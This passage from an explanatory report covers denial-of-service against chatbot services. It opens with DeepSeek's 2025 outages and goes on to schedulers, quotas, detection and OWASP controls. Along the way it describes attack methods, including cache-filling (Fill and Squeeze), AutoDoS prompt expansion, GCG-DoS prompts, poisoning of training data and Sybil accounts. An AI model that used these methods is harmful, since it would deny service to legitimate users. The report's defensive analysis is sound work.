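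Before that incident was over, DeepSeek also stopped selling API credit. Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025) reported on 6 February that the company did so because it lacked server resources, after two weeks of problems caused by high traffic. In a notice quoted in Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*, DeepSeek cited "current server resource constraints" and did not mention an attack. Sales resumed after nearly three weeks, but a company representative warned that capacity would still be tight during the day, according to The Japan Times (2025).

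| What DeepSeek reported | Cause it gave |
|---|---|
| Slow API and web chat, 27 January to 8 February | None |
| Limits on new registrations, from 28 January | Malicious attacks |
| No sales of API credit for most of February | Too little server capacity |

DeepSeek used both restrictions to deal with exhaustion, starving some users to protect service for the rest. People without an account couldn't register, and developers who had run out of credit couldn't buy more. Limiting registrations would help against either an attack or a surge of users, so the limits alone don't show which was the greater problem.

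Security companies did observe attacks. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* reports three waves against the address of DeepSeek's API on 25, 26 and 27 January, lasting 35 minutes on average. They were mainly reflection attacks, so they would have affected the network connection rather than the GPUs. The last wave began at 18:09 on 27 January. If it lasted 35 minutes, it ended almost three hours before DeepSeek first logged a problem at 21:33, so it does not explain the disruption that followed well. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* adds that NSFOCUS, which sells protection against such attacks, also saw two waves against the chat service.

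HTTP floods fit the timing better. According to the Chinese state news site Huanqiu, the security company 360 saw large numbers of web requests relayed through proxies from midday on 27 January. 360 said that these requests continued into the night and made the service unstable, and that DeepSeek switched to a different internet address early the next morning. Another Chinese company, XLab, placed the start of this phase a day later, on 28 January. Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) reports that XLab saw at least two botnets join the attack on 30 January.

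360 identified the botnets as RapperBot and HailBot, whose operators sell attacks. In August 2025, the US Department of Justice (2025) announced a charge against an Oregon man accused of administering RapperBot. A conviction would not establish who, if anyone, paid for an attack on DeepSeek.

None of these accounts shows that the attackers' requests reached the model. Ordinary demand alone could have overloaded the GPUs. In their survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek attracted huge traffic and underestimated how much computation R1's reasoning would need. Longer answers could plausibly have contributed, since a server that finishes ten 500-token answers per second can finish only about two 2,500-token answers per second. But the survey's only source for the claim is a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's social network, dated the day before DeepSeek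 opened its incident log.

DeepSeek probably faced both attacks and a capacity shortage. The shortage is better documented as a cause of lasting harm, because DeepSeek gave it as the reason for suspending credit sales for nearly three weeks.

### What outage reports can and cannot show

Disruptions to chatbot services are common, but public confirmation of an attack is rare. Ookla, which measures internet performance, analysed outage reports that US users submitted to Downdetector. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla counted a major disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. It calculated the median over the 471 days from January 2025 to mid-April 2026.

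ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 disruption days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. The 51 days were about 14 per cent of the quarter's 360 service-days (four services over 90 days). Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

Part of Claude's total may come from how Ookla set the threshold. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady flow only from mid-July, as more people started using it. If the roughly 195 days before mid-July were all quieter than the 276 days after, Claude's median for the whole period would equal the number of reports on the 41st quietest of those 276 days. A day in 2026 would then count as a disruption if it had ten times as many reports as a quiet day in the second half of 2025, when Claude may have had far fewer users.

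ChatGPT's higher normal volume has the opposite effect. The service had four of the five days with the most reports for any AI service in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but only two disruption days in early 2026. The counts show a real increase in complaints, but they are a poor way to rank the services.

Operators' own figures measure lost service more directly. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic's status data, which show that the Claude API was available about 99.05 per cent of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, with roughly 20 hours of disruption. In *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, Zahn (2026) counted 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude over the 90 days to early September.

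Complaints and downtime figures don't show why a service failed, so they are not evidence of attacks. A user whose prompt fails can't see what went wrong. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) lists possible faults in the application, the software that coordinates the models, the cloud provider, the login service and the network. In October 2025, for example, a database failure at Amazon's cloud business disrupted services that depended on it.

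On 3 September 2026, outage reports for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and the coding tool Cursor all rose within about half an hour. Although the providers identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the timing could easily look like a coordinated attack. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed* reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, while SpaceX attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its Memphis computing center. Cursor blamed the problems at Grok and Claude, whose models it uses.

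Operators sometimes give no explanation for an outage. Digital Watch's *Major service disruption affects DeepSeek chatbot in China* describes an outage of more than seven hours in March 2026 that DeepSeek did not officially explain. Given the company's history, an attack and a capacity shortage are both plausible, and the length of the outage does not make one more likely than the other.

### Retries that prolong an overload

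Users and their software can keep a chatbot overloaded after an attack or fault ends by resending failed requests, as agents can with a shared tool. Suppose a service that can handle 10 requests per second normally receives 8, and a fault stops it for a minute. When it restarts, 480 requests are waiting, and without retries it would clear them in four minutes.

Suppose each client program times out after 20 seconds and tries again, up to three attempts. A new request that joins the queue behind 480 others would wait 48 seconds, so its client times out before the server reaches it. Unless the server detects the timeout, it later generates an answer that nobody receives.

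With three attempts for each of the 8 original requests, 24 requests arrive per second and the queue grows by 14 per second. The GPUs are fully busy, but almost nobody gets an answer. Engineers call this a retry storm. The service can't recover until new requests fall below about 3.3 per second, even though it normally handles 8.

People also retry by hand. The Chinese version of DeepSeek's notice about the attacks asked users who couldn't register to wait a little and try again. Neither DeepSeek's log nor OpenAI's includes traffic figures, so it isn't possible to tell how much retries added to either disruption.

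The server can limit the damage by removing abandoned requests from the queue and by stopping answers whose recipients have disconnected. It can also reject new requests immediately when the queue is too long, which takes far less computing time than answering them too late. (Rate limits on individual customers are a separate defence.)

Many client programs wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, with a random variation so that they don't all return together. This breaks up sudden peaks and helps if the overload is brief. But in a long overload, three attempts per request still add up to 24 per second on average, however far apart they are. A client can instead limit its retries to a fixed share of its original requests. If every client set that limit at 10 per cent, the total would be 8.8 per second, and the service could work through the backlog.

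## What caps, quotas and fair scheduling can guarantee

Limiting retries keeps clients from making an overload worse, but an operator also has to limit the original requests. Operators usually cap the number of requests per minute, and how well this protects a service depends on the size of the requests.

Suppose each customer of the Qwen3-8B server from the earlier examples is allowed to send 60 requests a minute. The table compares a customer whose answers all have 500 tokens with one whose answers all have 32,000. It uses the normal rate of 34.78 milliseconds per token and gives the resources each would need if the server had unlimited room.

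| | 500-token answers | 32,000-token answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Output tokens per minute | 30,000 | 1.92 million | 64 |
| Time per answer | 17 seconds | 18.5 minutes | 64 |
| Answers in progress | 17 | 1,113 | 64 |
| Cache needed in tokens | 4,300 | 17.8 million | 4,096 |

Both customers obey the limit, but the one with long answers would need about 105 times the card's 170,000 tokens of cache. That is 4,096 (64 × 64) times as much as the other customer would need, because 64 times as many answers are in progress and each holds 64 times as many tokens on average.

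A quota of 32,000 tokens a minute would limit the bill but not memory use. A customer could use it for 64 answers a minute of 500 tokens each, which need about 4,600 tokens of cache. The same quota allows one new 32,000-token answer every minute. Each takes 18.5 minutes, so 18 or 19 would be in progress at once and need about 297,000 tokens of cache, far more than the card has.

A maximum answer length doesn't limit how many answers run at once, so it can't cap memory use by itself. An operator can cap it by limiting both the size of each request and the number in progress. If a customer may run two requests at a time, each with at most 8,000 tokens including the prompt, that customer can hold no more than 16,000 tokens of cache, although eleven such customers could still fill the card.

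The operator could also set one budget for the whole service, but a total doesn't determine who gets served. Suppose the server accepts 60 requests a minute in order of arrival, while an attacker sends 540 a minute and everyone else together sends 60. Legitimate users then get about 6 of the 60 places, so nine in ten of their requests go unanswered even though the GPU never runs out of memory.

### Limiting work before it starts

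Gu and colleagues contrast admission caps, which apply before the work starts, with emission caps, which limit only the results. Their survey covers image software as well as language models, and object detectors illustrate the difference. Many detectors propose overlapping boxes around possible objects, then compare the boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so 1,000 boxes make about 500,000 pairs and 30,000 make about 450 million.

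A detector limited to reporting 100 objects still makes all the comparisons between boxes. Allowing at most 1,000 boxes into the comparison does limit the work, though it may discard a box around a real object.

A cap on output tokens also limits decoding work, because an engine that stops after 500 tokens has run at most 500 decoding steps. The cap does not limit prefill, so prefill needs a separate limit on input tokens.

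Even for decoding, the cap has to count every token the model generates. A 500-token limit on the visible answer may still let the model write 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning first. Preemption also adds work that an output limit doesn't count. If the scheduler evicts a 4,000-token answer three times, the engine rebuilds the cache three times to deliver the same 4,000 tokens.

The same limit can be an emission cap for one stage and an admission cap for the next. Cutting a tool's result to 4,000 tokens limits the text an agent carries into every later prompt, but doesn't reduce the tool's own work. The gateway in Bounded Autonomy, the token-budget system for agents, likewise blocks a model call before the model reads the prompt.

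### Why encouragement is not a limit

An operator can also instruct or train a model to be brief, which lowers the average length of answers but doesn't set a maximum. If 99 out of 100 answers are 300 tokens long and the other is 32,000, that one answer accounts for more than half of the 61,700 tokens generated. An attacker only needs to find prompts that still produce long answers.

In their survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues caution that many proposed remedies are designed for efficiency rather than security. Such a method can save a provider a lot of money on ordinary traffic but do little against an attacker. For example, they describe training that penalizes repetitive text, and later work arguing that these penalties may not fully correct a model's tendency to repeat itself.

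Training a model on examples of attacks might make it more resistant. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but they consider it impractical for models with 70 billion parameters or more because it would take too much computation and might harm the model's other abilities.

They also object to strict length limits, which they think conflict with demand for long contexts, for example to analyse an entire code repository. This objection is strong for a general-purpose provider but weaker for a shop whose assistant answers delivery questions, since the shop could cap answers at 500 tokens and lose very little.

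### How the Virtual Token Counter shares a server

Limits on each customer also waste capacity. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) points out that a service with a per-minute request limit turns away a customer who exceeds it, even when the service's GPUs are idle. First-come-first-served order avoids that waste but lets one customer's requests delay everyone else's. The paper's scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), is meant to avoid both problems.

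VTC keeps a running token total for each client. When it admits a request, it adds the prompt's tokens to the client's total, then adds each output token as the model generates it. Output tokens can count for more than input tokens because they take longer to process. Whenever the server can take another request, VTC admits the oldest one from the waiting client with the lowest total. It doesn't need to know an answer's length in advance because it counts the tokens as they appear.

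Suppose an attacker with a total of 80,000 has 500 requests waiting, and a student with a total of 75,000 has one. A third client, with a total of 2,000, returns after a long absence. VTC raises the returning client's total to 75,000, the lowest among the clients already waiting. The student and the returning client both go ahead of the attacker's 500 requests.

Without this adjustment, the returning client could take every free place until its total had risen by 73,000, while the student waited. VTC therefore doesn't let clients save up unused service.

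Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on how unequal the service can become. For any two clients who both have requests waiting throughout a period, the difference in weighted tokens is at most

2 × max(input weight × longest prompt, output weight × tokens that fit in the batch)

The length of the period and the number of requests from each client don't affect this limit. The batch size affects it because VTC never removes a running request, so one client's requests can fill the whole batch before VTC has counted most of their output.

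On the 48 GB card, with output tokens counted double, the maximum difference is 2 × 2 × 170,000 = 680,000 weighted tokens, or 340,000 output tokens. The server takes about five minutes to generate that many when serving forty users. This is a weak guarantee for someone waiting for one answer, but the difference is about a third of one per cent of the server's output over a day.

Sheng and colleagues also show that a scheduler that never preempts requests and never holds back one that fits cannot reduce the worst-case difference below half of VTC's limit. They tested VTC on synthetic workloads and on traffic from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. First-come-first-served order, request limits and a version of VTC without the adjustment for returning clients each failed on at least one workload.

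Counting tokens this way underestimates the computation that very long prompts need, as a plain token quota does. VTC can measure usage with a different formula, and its fairness limit changes accordingly.

### What fair scheduling assumes

A further theorem covers a client with nothing running or waiting. That client's next request starts within a time that doesn't depend on how many requests the others send. It does depend on the number of clients, n, and is at most

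(n − 1) × maximum difference in service / slowest processing rate

If the example server never falls below 1,150 output tokens per second, or 2,300 weighted tokens per second, the limit is about five minutes with two clients and about eight hours with a hundred. These are worst cases rather than forecasts, but the guarantee becomes much weaker as clients are added.

The theorems also assume that each client is a separate party. If ten clients keep a server busy, each gets about a tenth of it. If one of them opens another 90 accounts, that person has 91 of the 100 clients and gets about 91 per cent of the server, while the other nine get about 1 per cent each. Security engineers call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack. A fair scheduler therefore has to divide capacity among units that are hard to create in large numbers, such as paying organizations.

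VTC keeps clients from starving one another, but it doesn't add capacity. If forty clients each need 100 tokens per second from a server that generates 1,150, each gets a fair share of about 29, which is too slow for all of them.

An attacker can also fill a quiet server before other clients arrive. VTC admits the attacker's long requests because no one else is waiting, and it can't remove them later. If the next client's request doesn't fit in the remaining memory, VTC admits nothing until that request fits, so head-of-line blocking can still happen.

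Wang and colleagues, whose Fill and Squeeze attack keeps the cache full, expect fair queueing to remove most of the blocking, but warn that an aggressive version could starve legitimate users with long contexts. They also discuss other scheduler changes, such as letting small requests pass a large one that doesn't fit, though an attacker could then send small requests to take those places. Evicting the request that uses the most memory would often remove the attacker's request, but would sometimes remove a legitimate user's request with a long document.

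With any of these changes, running requests would still slow one another down. A memory quota would help more directly by preventing any one customer from filling the server's cache. Wang and colleagues stress that the quota must apply to the person or company behind the accounts. Otherwise, one customer could fill the cache using ten accounts that each hold a tenth of it.

The attacker also relies on the gaps between streamed tokens, which lengthen as the cache fills, to judge when to send more requests. The provider can hide this signal by buffering its output, which makes the attack less efficient. Wang and colleagues tested only more GPUs and a shorter context, not any of these defences.

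### PD3F and its reputation scores

A scheduler can give fewer resources to clients whose past requests look like attacks. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of scheduling with early stopping of long answers.

PD3F calculates two scores after each request. A consumption score compares the request's running time, peak GPU use and output length with the average for harmless requests. A tendency score measures how closely the request's overall profile, including its memory use and input length, resembles that average. PD3F needs both because a harmless request with a long document can use a lot of resources.

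Each user has a separate queue and a reputation. A request with two normal scores raises the user's reputation, one with a single normal score lowers it slightly, and one with two abnormal scores lowers it in proportion to the resources used. In each round, the server takes requests from the users with the highest reputations. Users who have waited a long time regain some of their lost reputation, so they aren't shut out permanently.

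Reputation also determines how long an answer can become before PD3F tries to end it:

soft limit = minimum + (current reputation / initial reputation) × (maximum − minimum)

The soft limit is at least twice the average answer length. If answers average 300 tokens and the system's maximum is 4,096, a user with half the initial reputation has a soft limit of 600 + 0.5 × (4,096 − 600) = 2,348 tokens. Beyond that point, PD3F raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token, and raises it further if the text repeats itself. The answer may still continue for a while, so the service also needs the hard maximum.

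Zhang and colleagues simulated ten users with five requests each on six open models. When some of the requests came from AutoDoS, the attack that expands a question into many subquestions, PD3F raised the rate of completed harmless requests by nearly 500 per cent over first-come-first-served scheduling and by about 200 per cent over round-robin scheduling, in which users take turns. Neither of those schedulers counts tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much PD3F would add to one that does, such as VTC.

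In tests with a larger share of malicious requests, the design's scheduling raised the rate of completed harmless requests by more than 80 per cent on average, and its early stopping cut total processing time by about half.

PD3F can also slow a service that isn't under attack. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the server took 132 minutes instead of 79 to process 50 harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues describe PD3F's normal performance as comparable to the alternatives, which was true for most of the models.

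The design also depends on stable identities. PD3F can score a request only after the request finishes, and every new user starts with the full initial reputation. An attacker's first request from each new account can therefore run to the system's maximum before early stopping begins.

### What a global limit costs ordinary users

Opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker get around a limit on all untrusted users combined, but legitimate users have to share that limit with the attacker. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) examines this trade-off in an image classification system. A small model on each device answers when it is confident and passes uncertain images to a larger model in the cloud. The attack slightly alters images to make the small model uncertain.

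The main experiment has 50 clients, each sending one image per second. Normally about 46 per cent of the images go to the cloud, or 23 per second. When half the clients are malicious and all their images go to the cloud, the cloud receives 25 + 25 × 0.46 = 36.5 images per second, which is about the most its model can process. The attack therefore takes the model to its limit without any client sending more images than before.

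The proposed defence, Bounded Escalation, limits access to the cloud model. Each client has an allowance that holds up to five requests and refills at 0.69 requests per second. Logged-in clients go first in the queue, and others can enter it only while fewer than 32 of its 64 places are taken. An optional allowance shared by all clients who haven't logged in holds 20 requests and refills at 14.95 per second. If the defence refuses a request, the user gets the small model's answer.

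Individual allowances add up, so 25 attackers could send at most 25 × (5 + 0.69 × 60) = 1,160 requests to the cloud in one minute. If they split into 250 identities, they could send up to 11,600. The global allowance permits 20 + 14.95 × 60 = 917 requests a minute, however many identities share it.

In the Sybil test, the 250 false identities together sent only 25 requests per second to the cloud, with each well within its individual allowance. Without the global limit, only 0.1 per cent of accepted requests from logged-in users took longer than 100 milliseconds, compared with 90.5 per cent of those from legitimate users who hadn't logged in, because logged-in users had priority.

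The global limit removed nearly all these delays but gave many users worse answers. Legitimate users who hadn't logged in needed about 6 cloud requests per second, and the attackers sent 25. Together they competed for 14.95 places per second, so the limit would refuse about 52 per cent of both the legitimate and the malicious requests. Gu and colleagues estimate that the global limit lowered accuracy across all legitimate requests from 89.7 to 85.5 per cent.

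In a related test without split identities, the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate cloud requests during the attack was 1.6 to 1.7 seconds. The full defence reduced it to 100 milliseconds when requests arrived at random, or 388 milliseconds when clients sent them in sync. These figures exclude requests that the cloud refused.

The limit was also stricter than necessary. Logged-in users needed about 5.5 cloud requests per second, so the total under the limit was about 20.5 per second, or 56 per cent of capacity. Raising the limit to 25 per second would have used 84 per cent of capacity and refused only about 19 per cent of the requests from users who hadn't logged in, but delays would have been longer. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that other settings refuse fewer legitimate requests.

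The queue simulation used measured processing times and ignored network delay. The cloud model handled one image at a time, and each image took about the same amount of work. A similar limit on a language model would have to count tokens or memory. Refusing requests would also harm users more at a chatbot with no smaller model to fall back on, because they would get no answer.

### Detecting malicious prompts

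Detection could avoid this burden on legitimate users by turning away only the attacker. If a filter recognizes a malicious prompt before prefill, the model does no work on it and everyone else can keep generous limits. Detection also suits attacks with recognizable traces, such as gibberish prompts.

The evidence suggests no single filter covers enough attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared several detection methods against three attacks: AutoDoS; GCG-DoS, which searches for prompts that keep a model writing; and poisoning of a model's training data. A filter for improbable text worked against GCG-DoS and poisoning but missed AutoDoS, whose prompts are fluent. A model asked to judge each prompt caught AutoDoS and GCG-DoS but missed requests to poisoned models. Of the methods compared, only PD3F's, which uses resource measurements, worked against all three.

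An attacker can also design inputs to pass the filter. ReasoningBomb's problems and plain requests for very long text already look like ordinary use. In the image experiments, Gu and colleagues tested twelve ways of cleaning up inputs before they reached the small model, and attacks designed against those methods defeated them.

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 98 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 requests are malicious, it catches 98 of them and flags 999 harmless ones, so about nine in ten flagged requests are harmless. Blocking every flagged request would deny service to the harmless ones too.

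Detection is safer when the response to an alarm is mild. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking how much output each user generates for a given amount of input, then temporarily isolating or slowing those who repeatedly reach the maximum. A teacher who asks for a thousand quiz questions might then wait longer instead of losing access. The ordinary limits on tokens and memory would still apply to any attack that detection missed.

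### Where OWASP's controls apply

OWASP's 2025 entry on unbounded consumption recommends fifteen controls. Several, such as watermarking outputs and hiding token probabilities, mainly concern model theft. The table shows how the controls most relevant to denial of service apply to starvation and exhaustion.

| OWASP control | Against exhaustion | Against starvation |
|---|---|---|
| Input size limits | Limit the prefill and cache that one prompt needs | Little effect on who goes first |
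| Rate limits and user quotas | Limit one account, but not many accounts together | Stop one account crowding out others, but can lock out a user whose quota is gone |
| Managing each user's share of resources | Limits memory use if the share includes the cache | Protects other users if identities are reliable |
| Timeouts and throttling | Free memory and workers sooner | Release a worker from a stalled tool, but may end a slow legitimate task |
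| Limits on queued actions, with added capacity | Keep the backlog short and enlarge the pool | Shorten waits, but new tasks may be refused |
| Graceful degradation | Keeps part of the service running | Gives users a simpler answer instead of none |
| Monitoring | Reveals a full pool | Reveals starvation only if it tracks waits by user or task |
| Training against malicious queries | May reduce some attacks, with no fixed limit | No guarantee |

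OWASP's 2023 entry also recommends capping resource use per request or step so that complex requests run more slowly. Slowing a request leaves more computing time for other users, but the request then holds its cache for longer. An answer that needs 32,000 tokens of cache occupies that memory for 37 minutes at half speed, instead of 18.5 minutes at full speed. A system that throttles speed therefore also needs a memory limit.

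OWASP's 2025 entry recommends adding capacity automatically as demand grows. Automatic scaling can turn exhaustion into denial of wallet. An owner who sets a spending limit can reserve part of the budget for known customers, so an attack doesn't use up their share.
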